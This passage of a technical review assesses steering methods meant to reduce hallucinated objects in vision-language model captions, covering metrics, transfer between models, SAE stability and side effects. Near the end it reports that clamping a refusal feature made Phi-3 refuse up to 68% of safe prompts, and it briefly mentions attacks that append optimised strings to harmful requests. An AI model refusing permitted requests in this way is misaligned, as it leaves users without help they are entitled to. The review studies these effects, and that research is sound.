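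The late layer of Qwen2-VL also looks doubtful on CHAIR_I. Steering at layer 24 nearly halves the number of faulty captions but raises CHAIR_I from 7.2 to 8.0. The steered captions therefore either name far fewer objects or have more false objects in each faulty caption. If every faulty caption contained one false object, for example, the number of objects named would fall from about 2,800 to about 1,300. Steering at layer 8 or layer 12 improves both scores on both models, so these layers are a safer choice on this evidence.

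In LLaVA-1.6, the best strength rises from 1.5 at layer 8 to 15 at layer 24, as we would expect if activation norms grow with depth. In Qwen2-VL, the strength has little effect at the later layers. Clamped values of 5, 10 and 15 gave CHAIR_S scores of 23.8, 23.6 and 24.4 at layer 20, and 20.8, 21.0 and 21.4 at layer 24.

LLaVA-NeXT, where SAVE also uses replacement, responded just as weakly. The missing reconstruction control therefore matters here too. Without it, the large drop in CHAIR_S is weak evidence that visual understanding features work outside the LLaVA family.

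Qwen2-VL-7B is also the newest model in these tests. *SAE++* and *Dr. No* use SAE features to steer newer models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3.5-2B respectively, but for different purposes. Their results don't show whether SSL or SAVE would improve the captions of newer models.

### The same two directions in other models

For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, Hua and colleagues kept the two directions from LLaVA-NeXT and changed only the layer and the strength:

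| Measure | LLaVA-1.5, layer 31, $\gamma = 0.8$ | InstructBLIP, layer 8, $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 49.44 → 41.08 | 45.44 → 38.52 |
| CHAIR_I | 14.19 → 12.02 | 13.07 → 11.45 |
| Average caption length | 83.0 → 82.3 | 92.1 → 102.6 |
| POPE F1 | 84.99 → 85.44 | 85.37 → 85.16 |

Captions improve, with CHAIR_S falling by 17% on LLaVA-1.5 and 15% on InstructBLIP, compared with 15% on LLaVA-NeXT. Shorter captions can't explain the drop on LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP. The InstructBLIP result is less certain because its score had a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs.

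Other tests give less support. InstructBLIP's F1 on POPE fell slightly with SSL, although Hua and colleagues say that SSL consistently improves POPE results across architectures. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open-ended questions about 24 varied images, GPT-4o's rating of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 5.33 to 4.72 out of 10, while its rating of InstructBLIP's rose from 5.51 to 5.57.

Surprisingly, the directions work as well in other models as in their own. LLaVA-NeXT-8B is built on Llama 3, while LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use Vicuna models, which descend from earlier Llama generations. All three have residual streams with 4,096 dimensions, so we can copy a vector from one model to another, but it won't necessarily represent the same thing in each.

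To see why, take a model and rotate its whole residual stream, replacing every activation $x$ with $Qx$. If a weight matrix $W$ reads from the stream, we can replace it with $WQ^\top$, and it still gets the same result:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qx) = Wx$$

The rotated model produces exactly the same text if the matrices that write to the residual stream are changed to match the rotation. Since training rewards the output, there is little reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same orientation.

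A feature vector copied into another model can strengthen the wrong concept, as a quarter turn of the toy dictionary shows. Suppose $(0.6, 0.8)$ stands for "fork" and $(0.8, -0.6)$ for "chair". The rotation sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so in the rotated model "fork" is $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and "chair" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we copy the original fork vector into this model, we strengthen "chair". The error is in the vector's direction, so scaling the vector to each token's length, as SSL does, would not correct it.

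If the orientations are unrelated, a push of 80% of the token's length would typically move the token only about 1.3% of its length in the intended direction, because random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. The rest of the push would act like a random vector.

### Would a random vector do the same?

Steering LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP with random vectors of the same size is the control needed to tell whether SSL's directions keep some of their meaning in these models. If twenty random pairs rarely lowered CHAIR_S as much as SSL's pair, that would be good evidence that they do. Each random pair should get the same search for the best layer and strength, because even a meaningless vector might help at one of 32 layers. Random features from the same dictionary would be a useful second control, since decoder directions may share properties that arbitrary vectors lack.

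Reversing the signs of the two pushes raised CHAIR scores on all three models, but this can't replace the control. For a small push, CHAIR_S changes roughly in proportion to the strength:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S(\gamma) \approx \text{CHAIR}_S(0) + k\gamma$$

The slope $k$ depends on the directions, and reversing a push reverses its effect. For random directions, $k$ would be negative about half the time, and adding them would then lower the score while reversing them would raise it, as with SSL. This is only approximate because SSL's pushes are large, but it shows that passing the reversal test in another model isn't necessarily impressive.

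The best layers also differ widely between models. The same directions work best in the middle of LLaVA-NeXT, at layer 1 or the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5, and at shallow layers in InstructBLIP. Hua and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP connects text and images earlier. This is possible, because it uses a separate network to condense the picture into a few image tokens before the language model processes it. But we would also expect an irregular pattern if the directions meant something different in each model.

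The effect at layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 may have another explanation. The language model has only 32 layers, so at most one layer can still attend to the edited image tokens. The faithful direction can therefore hardly influence the caption, and most of the effect must come from subtracting the hallucinatory direction from the generated tokens.

So close to the output, this subtraction works almost like a fixed preference for some words over others. Let $r_w$ be the vector that the model uses to score word $w$, and let $u$ be the hallucinatory direction scaled to length one. If we ignore the last layer and assume that $u$ is at right angles to the activation $x$, the word's score after normalisation is proportional to

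$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \gamma^2}} \left( r_w \cdot \frac{x}{\|x\|} - \gamma \, r_w \cdot u \right)$$

The second term gives each word in the vocabulary its own fixed bonus or penalty at every step, regardless of the picture or the preceding words. A penalty on "several" or "additionally", for example, might reduce the number of risky objects the model mentions without making it use the image better. Hua and colleagues could compute $r_w \cdot u$ for the whole vocabulary to see which words the direction suppresses.

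### Translating a direction instead of copying it

Separately trained models may still represent concepts in similar arrangements, even if the orientations differ. We can then estimate a rotation from concepts that both models represent and use it to translate a direction. If $v_t^A$ and $v_t^B$ are the vectors for concept $t$ in models A and B, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_t \left\| R v_t^A - v_t^B \right\|^2$$

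For the quarter turn above, this would recover $Q$ and translate "fork" correctly.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tested this on language models by comparing translated steering vectors with vectors computed directly in the target model. Of the translation methods, Procrustes worked best and kept much of the direct vectors' effect. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a different map, fitted to the vectors that each model uses to score words. The researchers transferred steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and in most cases the effects followed similar trends. They say the transfer depends on the word vectors having similar orientations in the two models.

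*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the idea to vision models. It compares the translated vector with a random direction and with a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts, two controls that SSL's transfer test lacks. The second control tests whether the correct pairing matters or whether any fitted rotation would work as well.

Transferring a direction to another model also requires choosing a layer in that model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns which layers of two models correspond. On all three of its datasets, this transferred interventions better than the other alignment methods, and matching layers by relative depth came second. Hua and colleagues use different relative depths for SSL, taking its directions from 78% of the way through LLaVA-NeXT and applying them 97% of the way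 through LLaVA-1.5 and a quarter of the way through InstructBLIP.

For SSL, researchers could run both models on the same captioned images, fit a rotation between their activations on the same object words, and steer LLaVA-1.5 with the rotated directions. If these did no better than the directions copied without rotation, the improvement would probably come from something other than what the directions represent in the original model.

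### Other visual tasks

Park and colleagues' small gains on MME, described earlier, are little evidence that a feature found with one kind of question also helps with others. The model scored 200, the maximum, on existence questions whether it was steered with the features from object-presence questions or those from broader AMBER questions. Park and colleagues attribute the equal scores to both searches using information about existence, but the test couldn't have shown a difference when both scores were at the maximum. Larger sets of colour, count and position questions would better test whether broader training questions lead to more useful features.

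A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense about a picture, gives stronger evidence. SAVE raised multiple-choice accuracy from 66.89% to 70.04% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 65.58% to 66.81% on LLaVA-NeXT. The LLaVA-1.6 result used layer 20 and a strength of 5, a setting that slightly increased false objects in captions. A feature found with object questions can therefore help with other questions even when it doesn't reduce object hallucination in captions.

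### Would a retrained dictionary contain the same feature?

SSL and SAVE select their features from particular dictionaries. Retraining the SAE from a different random initialization would produce different features, and the search might find no equivalent of the feature it originally selected.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often features have equivalents in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, starting from different random seeds. Li paired the features of every two SAEs so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall, then ablated each sampled feature and its match separately. Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if

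$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \leq 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test images. In other words, the difference between the two effects could be at most half as large as the original effect.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
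| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches, so the features that passed did not do so by chance. Many features still depend on the particular training run. Few of the failures passed when Li combined several features from the second SAE, so feature splitting is not their main cause.

Larger dictionaries may be less stable. In a development run on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% at half that size. The LLaVA-NeXT dictionary is much larger, at 131,072 features. We can't extrapolate from an image encoder to a language model, but the result is a reason to check whether SSL's two features reappear in a retrained SAE.

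Ablation is a more demanding test than the addition that SSL uses. To have the same effect when ablated, two features must point the same way and be active on the same tokens with similar strength. Li measures how closely their contributions at the edited layer agree with

$$1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho c s$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $s$ is the cosine between the activation patterns, and $\rho$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.95$, $s = 0.9$ and $\rho = 1$, the result is 0.29, just above Li's limit of 0.25. If we instead add each direction with the same step size, the activation patterns no longer matter and the error is $2 - 2c = 0.10$.

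But the activation patterns still matter for choosing the feature. A retrained dictionary might contain nearly the same faithful direction, but SSL's search might select a different feature because the equivalent one is active on slightly different words. Hasanov and colleagues found the same top features in three repeated searches for Dr. No, but this shows only that their search is stable within one dictionary. To test the whole method, researchers would have to retrain the SAE several times, repeat the search on each version, and compare the captions. A dense steering vector avoids this source of variation because it needs no SAE.

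### Can a dictionary trained on text be used for images?

Good SAEs already exist for several text-only language models, often with a written label for every feature. If these SAEs also worked on image tokens, researchers wouldn't have to train a new dictionary for every vision-language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they do, using models they built from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B and several image encoders.

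With an ordinary projector, the text dictionaries reconstructed image tokens inaccurately until the last layers of Gemma 2 and throughout Llama 3.1 8B, so we shouldn't assume that every language model gradually turns image tokens into something like text.

Their solution, VISTA (unrelated to the dense steering method of the same name), trains the projector to produce tokens that the text SAE can reconstruct. It adds the SAE's reconstruction error on image tokens to the usual language-modelling loss:

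$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \left\| \text{SAE}_l(x_v^l) - x_v^l \right\|_2^2$$

Here $x_v^l$ is an image token at layer $l$, and $M$ contains the first five layers. The language model, SAE and encoder stay fixed while the projector is trained, which takes about 200 to 290 GPU hours. The method therefore reuses the dictionary but not an existing vision-language model. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the method roughly tripled how often the most active text features matched something in the image.

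To test steering, Kravets and colleagues took 100 COCO images and tried to remove or replace one object by editing only the tokens inside its box. A language model gave each result 2 points for a clean change, 1 if the new description also contained invented details, and 0 for failure. The average scores with Gemma 2 2B were:

| Encoder | Projector | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.06 |
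| DINOv2 | VISTA | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | VISTA | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The new projector greatly improves the results with DINOv2 but slightly worsens them with CLIP, the encoder in the LLaVA models. One reason may be that CLIP's image tokens often represent objects in other parts of the image. When a text feature matched an object in the image, the token that activated it most strongly was inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP.

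Even with DINOv2, 49 of the 100 removals introduced details that weren't in the image. In one example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt with a red scarf. Removals like this wouldn't correct a hallucination, because they would replace one false object with another.

The new projector also changes how often the model hallucinates without any steering. From the published precision and recall on POPE, we can calculate how often each model says "yes" to an absent object:

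| Language model and encoder | Ordinary projector | VISTA projector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, CLIP | 11% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, DINOv2 | 8% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CLIP | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DINOv2 | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 24% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DINOv2 | 32% | 11% |

The overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 with DINOv2 rises from 76.6% to 84.2%, but false affirmations double in two of the Gemma models. The Gemma model with the largest drop in false affirmations also recognises fewer of the objects that are present, 62% instead of 75%. Making image tokens easier to describe with text features therefore doesn't reliably reduce hallucination.

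A text dictionary might be more useful for finding directions than for interpreting image tokens. Gan and colleagues used text this way in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, finding each direction from a few sentences with an anchor word for the visual concept. Adding such a direction doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct any image tokens. It also avoids the main problem with SSL's transfer, because a vision-language model that starts from a text model's weights probably keeps much of that model's orientation.

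## What does the steering damage?

Very strong steering removes almost all false objects from captions, but it also makes the captions unusable. At the strengths that Hua and colleagues and Park and colleagues chose, the models still write usable captions, and most of their scores on general tests hold up. Exceptions include less detailed answers from LLaVA-NeXT and less accurate ones from LLaVA-1.5. Neither group measured how many real objects the steering also removes from the captions.

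### Broken text can score well

Hua and colleagues ran SSL at several values of $\gamma$, the length of the push as a fraction of the token's own length. Each cell gives CHAIR_S, CHAIR_I and average caption length:

| $\gamma$ | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.60 / 8.03 / 166 | 49.44 / 14.19 / 83 | 45.44 / 13.07 / 92 |
| 0.2 | 28.36 / 7.38 / 163 | 48.16 / 14.10 / 83 | 38.52 / 11.45 / 103 |
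| 0.4 | 27.92 / 6.69 / 158 | 47.16 / 14.04 / 83 | 10.16 / 7.90 / 64 |
| 0.6 | 25.20 / 6.46 / 163 | 45.96 / 13.36 / 84 | 0.76 / 21.99 / 350 |
| 0.8 | 22.28 / 5.14 / 186 | 41.08 / 12.02 / 82 | – |
| 1.0 | 13.28 / 4.06 / 164 | 33.80 / 10.18 / 86 | – |
| 1.5 | 2.56 / 0.59 / 54 | 17.16 / 7.66 / 275 | – |

The highest strength tested gave the best CHAIR_S score on every model, but Hua and colleagues chose 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. They warn that values above 1.0 disrupt the LLaVA models and produce abnormal scores.

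InstructBLIP shows the breakdown most clearly. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a CHAIR_S of 0.76% means that about four of the 500 captions contain a false object. If each of the four contains just one, a CHAIR_I of 22% implies that all 500 captions together mention only about

$$\frac{3.8}{0.22} \approx 17$$

objects. The same calculation gives at least 1,700 for the unsteered captions, which are about a quarter as long. The steered model therefore writes a lot of text that names almost nothing. The total would be higher if those four captions repeated false objects many times, but that would also be a breakdown.

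LLaVA-NeXT fails differently at $\gamma = 1.5$. Its captions shrink to a third of their length, yet the two scores imply at least 2,200 object mentions, or more than four per caption. The captions could be short, correct lists or one correct word repeated over and over, and CHAIR does not distinguish between these cases.

A worked example shows what recall adds. Suppose 100 photographs contain five annotated objects each, 500 in all, and we compare four sets of captions:

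| Captions | True objects named | False objects named | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 350 | 50, in 45 captions | 45% | 12.5% | 70% | 78% |
| Repaired | 350 | 20, in 18 captions | 18% | 5.4% | 70% | 80% |
| Terse | 196 | 4, in 4 captions | 4% | 2.0% | 39% | 56% |
| Broken | 3 | 1, in 1 caption | 1% | 25% | 0.6% | 1% |

F1 here combines recall with the share of mentioned objects that are actually in the image. CHAIR_S ranks the broken captions first and the repaired ones third. CHAIR_I scores the broken captions poorly but still ranks the terse ones above the repaired ones. The terse captions have lost almost half of the real objects, and only recall and F1 reflect this loss.

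Without recall at each strength, we can't tell at which strength SSL starts to do damage. At $\gamma = 1.0$, LLaVA-NeXT's captions have their normal length and less than half the original CHAIR_S, which looks much better than the chosen setting. Either Hua and colleagues passed over a large improvement, or the captions had already deteriorated in a way that neither CHAIR nor length measures.

### How close SAVE's best settings are to failure

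Park and colleagues treat corrupted captions as failures and give them no score. Otherwise, a reply containing only a request for more information about the image would have received a perfect CHAIR score, because it mentions no objects.

On LLaVA-1.6, the captions broke down at a strength of 3 at layer 8, and at a strength of 5 at layers 12 and 16. The best working strengths at these layers were 1.5, 3 and 3, so the breakdown came at no more than twice the best strength. Layers 8 and 12 therefore leave little room for error, although they are the safer choice on CHAIR scores. Park and colleagues report no corrupted captions at layers 20 and 24 at any strength up to 15.

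POPE can miss this kind of failure. At layer 16 and strength 5, steering corrupted the captions, but F1 on POPE was 89.15, almost the same as without steering. The POPE test lets the model write at most two tokens, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still write a paragraph.

### Detail, knowledge and reasoning

Hua and colleagues used LLaVA-Bench to check the quality of SSL's answers. GPT-4o saw each image with the steered and unsteered answers in random order and rated both from 1 to 10 for accuracy and detail. Its instructions were to give no credit for hallucinated details. Each score averages four ratings per question:

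| Model | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.29 → 6.37 | 6.03 → 5.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.33 → 4.72 | 4.70 → 4.57 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.51 → 5.57 | 4.11 → 4.26 |

The SSL paper concludes that its method improves accuracy on diverse and challenging tasks. But the two gains are smaller than 0.1 points, while LLaVA-1.5 loses 0.62. The test has only 60 questions and the paper reports no spread, so the gains are too small to interpret, and even the larger losses may be partly noise.

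The biggest change in the table is the 13% loss of detail on LLaVA-NeXT. SSL shortened the model's COCO captions by only 2%, so a stable caption length is weak evidence that the descriptions are still as informative. On LLaVA-1.5, SSL lowered CHAIR_S by more than eight points but also reduced accuracy, so a model can name fewer false objects in captions and still answer other questions less accurately.

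For SAVE, Park and colleagues report MM-Vet scores by skill:

| Skill | LLaVA-1.6 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 45.2 → 44.3 | 40.9 → 43.1 |
| Reading text | 36.5 → 42.0 | 41.0 → 43.1 |
| Knowledge | 33.6 → 30.5 | 25.4 → 30.2 |
| Language generation | 36.0 → 32.1 | 27.5 → 32.5 |
| Spatial awareness | 35.5 → 42.7 | 42.4 → 43.1 |
| Maths | 26.5 → 26.5 | 19.2 → 22.7 |
| Total | 42.2 → 43.7 | 41.8 → 42.2 |

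With SAVE, LLaVA-1.6 scores higher on reading text and locating things in the picture, but lower on questions that need outside knowledge or a longer written answer. This looks like a trade-off, which would fit Park and colleagues' view that SAVE makes the model rely more on the image and less on what it learned from text. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, the knowledge and generation scores rise by about five points each. SAVE uses a different feature and a different steering operation there, so the effects may really differ between the models, but several of these changes could also be noise.

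LLaVA-NeXT's total score rises by only 0.4 points, although every skill score rises by at least 0.7. This can happen if the model improves on questions that need many skills and gets worse on simpler ones, because one question may count towards several skills.

SAVE's gains on A-OKVQA are evidence against a general loss of knowledge. The benchmark doesn't test language generation, since the model only has to pick an option.

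The bigger problem is that none of these tests used SAVE's best caption setting, which on LLaVA-1.6 is layer 24 with a strength of 15. Park and colleagues ran both general tests at layer 20, with a strength of 3 for MM-Vet and 5 for A-OKVQA. On LLaVA-NeXT they clamped the feature to 10 for both general tests and to 15 for captions. The general tests therefore show that gentler steering does little harm, but at those settings it also did little or nothing for captions. Running MM-Vet again at layer 24 with a strength of 15 would show how much the setting that greatly improves captions harms general performance.

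### How much of the gain is length?

We can extend the earlier length estimate for SAVE, which assumes a constant rate of false objects per token, to the other methods that Park and colleagues timed on LLaVA-NeXT. The expected CHAIR_S is what each method would score if it changed only the length of the captions:

| Method | Tokens | Expected CHAIR_S | Measured CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 215 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
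| VTI | 248 | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| DeCo | 220 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| VISTA | 192 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| SAVE | 174 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Devils | 60 | 11.0 | 21.4 |

VTI is the only method that does clearly better than its caption length predicts. SAVE does about as well as predicted, and Devils, which has the lowest measured score, does far worse. The prediction is least reliable for Devils because captions tend to name the main objects early, so a short caption has more objects per token. Devils also lowered CHAIR_I from 9.0 to 7.0, so its captions are not simply shortened versions of the unsteered ones.

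Park and colleagues could easily test this directly by asking the unsteered model for shorter descriptions, adjusting the prompt until they average 174 tokens, and comparing the CHAIR scores and recall with SAVE's. If the results were the same, a user could get SAVE's benefit on this model by asking for a shorter caption.

### What the methods cost to run

SSL needs one scaling and one addition for each token it edits, and Hua and colleagues measured almost no increase in running time. In Park and colleagues' test, SAVE took 8.86 seconds, compared with 8.00 for the unsteered model, even though SAVE generated fewer tokens. SAVE was still faster than DeCo (10.85 seconds) and VTI (12.55 seconds).

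Computation rose by 5.5%, from about 38,200 to 40,300 billion operations. Park and colleagues also divide these totals by the number of tokens, which makes SAVE appear to use 30% more computation. This is misleading because the model does most of its computation on the image and the prompt, before it generates any tokens. VTI generated 33 more tokens than the unsteered model and needed only about 500 billion more operations, or 15 billion per additional token.

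At that rate, SAVE's shorter captions should have saved about 600 billion operations, so the SAE must have added about 2,700 billion. Encoding one token with the 131,072-feature dictionary takes about 1.1 billion operations, and decoding it without shortcuts takes about the same number. The added operations are enough to encode and decode more than a thousand tokens, far more than a question contains, so the SAE probably processed the image tokens too. This would be wasteful if SAVE edits only the query. If SAVE also replaced the image tokens with their reconstructions, the missing reconstruction control would matter even more.

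Most of the computation goes into training the SAEs, before any steering. Comparing five layers required five SAEs for LLaVA-1.6 and five for Qwen2-VL. The LLaVA-1.6 SAEs have about 32,000 features each and were trained on 1.5 billion tokens from roughly 1.2 million image-caption pairs. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, so a single pass over this data takes as much computation as generating about 550,000 captions in the efficiency test. Training one SAE on the resulting activations adds roughly a tenth to that. SAEs for several layers can share the same pass through the model, but each new vision-language model needs its own pass.

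SSL avoids training an SAE by using an existing dictionary. A dense steering vector needs no SAE, only the labelled examples, which are a tiny amount of data compared with what training an SAE requires.

### Side effects in text models

Researchers have studied the side effects of SAE steering more closely in text models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Outside that range, which was the same for all 29 features, accuracy dropped sharply.

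Side effects appeared even within the harmless range. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active in text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. But strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives" reduced bias in all nine categories tested and maintained accuracy on the bias questions. Anthropic estimated each answer from ten samples, so small effects are uncertain. It concludes that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

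O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found more serious damage. They clamped one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it reject more harmful requests. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the refusal rates come from the WildGuard test set:

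| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Refusal steering made the model refuse more safe prompts, as expected, but it also cut the model's maths accuracy by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting the questions wrong. On MMLU it had started to favour option C. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error when they steered, which rules out lost information as the cause. Strengthening a philosophy feature hurt some benchmarks even more, so the damage is not specific to refusal. One steered answer claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.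 Refusal steering in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered MMLU accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

These results show that steering with a feature that has a clear meaning can damage skills that seem unrelated to it, and that researchers have to test those skills to notice. We can't infer from them how much SSL or SAVE harms a vision-language model, since the features, layers and strengths all differ. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report a text-only test such as MMLU or GSM8K. Such a test would be simple to add, because the language model inside LLaVA also answers text questions.

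*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a side effect similar to the recall problem. Steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained text models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid this difference. A fall in CHAIR_S could likewise hide a drop in mentions of objects in general.

Goyal and Daumé propose three checks of whether steering changes only what it should: whether it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether that related behaviour holds up when the inputs change. For hallucination, the second check would include whether the model still names the objects present and describes their colours and numbers correctly. The third would repeat this with other prompts and photographs unlike those in COCO. SSL and SAVE provide some evidence on the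 first check and much less on the other two.

### Ways to limit the damage

SSL scales its steering to each token's length to prevent excessive steering, but a strength that is safe for one model can still be too strong for another. At $\gamma = 0.6$, LLaVA-NeXT still writes full captions, while InstructBLIP writes long text that names almost no objects. Hua and colleagues steer the two models at different layers, which may explain part of this difference. They also compared scaled and fixed steering only on CHAIR, so there is no evidence that scaling preserves detail or accuracy.

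Another option is to steer only when necessary. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a classifier to leave safe prompts unsteered, and Anthropic lists conditional steering as future work. The best evidence for captions comes from REVIS, the dense method whose threshold stopped LLaVA-1.5 from endlessly repeating a word. This is a good sign for conditional steering in general, but SSL and SAVE have no gate, and Dr. No's gate was for declining questions.

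Deciding when to steer is harder for captions than for refusals because the decision has to come before each false word. SSL's two features are most informative once the object word is in the text. If they worked equally well one token earlier, steering only where they indicate an error would leave about 73% of correct mentions untouched but miss about 27% of the false ones. Researchers would first have to measure whether the features can predict an error before the word appears.

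Lower strengths can also help. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features together and tested them against attacks that append an optimised string of text to a harmful request. Clamping both to 4 cut the attacks' success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by only three points and GSM8K rose by two. Clamping both to 12 reduced MMLU to 26%, which is about chance. Combining features may therefore be useful at low strengths even when it does severe damage at high ones. Park and colleagues tested combinations of visual features only at full strength, so it is not known whether weaker combinations would work for captions.

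Researchers might also avoid the most disruptive features from the start. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether cheap statistics can identify them before any steering. Duan added 300 features, one at a time, to the last token of texts in each of four language models. The measure of side effects was the number of features at a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the model's next-word scores. For a small push, a later feature $u_k$ changes by approximately

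$$\Delta u_k \approx \alpha \, \nabla u_k \cdot d_j$$

so a decoder direction $d_j$ that overlaps with what many later features respond to should disturb many of them. Duan therefore predicted side effects from statistics such as the overlap between decoder directions, how often features are active together, and the direction's immediate effect on word scores.

On Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy. On Gemma 2 2B the difference was only 4%, and the most informative statistic varied from model to model. The predictions also didn't help Duan find features with a more consistent effect in Llama. In both groups, a feature's effect in a single context had an average cosine of only about 0.2 with its mean effect, so the same steering changed the output quite differently from one text to another.

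This kind of screening could shorten the list of candidates for SSL or SAVE with little effort. But Duan used small pushes in text models and counted disturbed features rather than wrong answers. A feature that passes would still need to be tested for damage to recall and general skills at the steering strength that reduces false objects.
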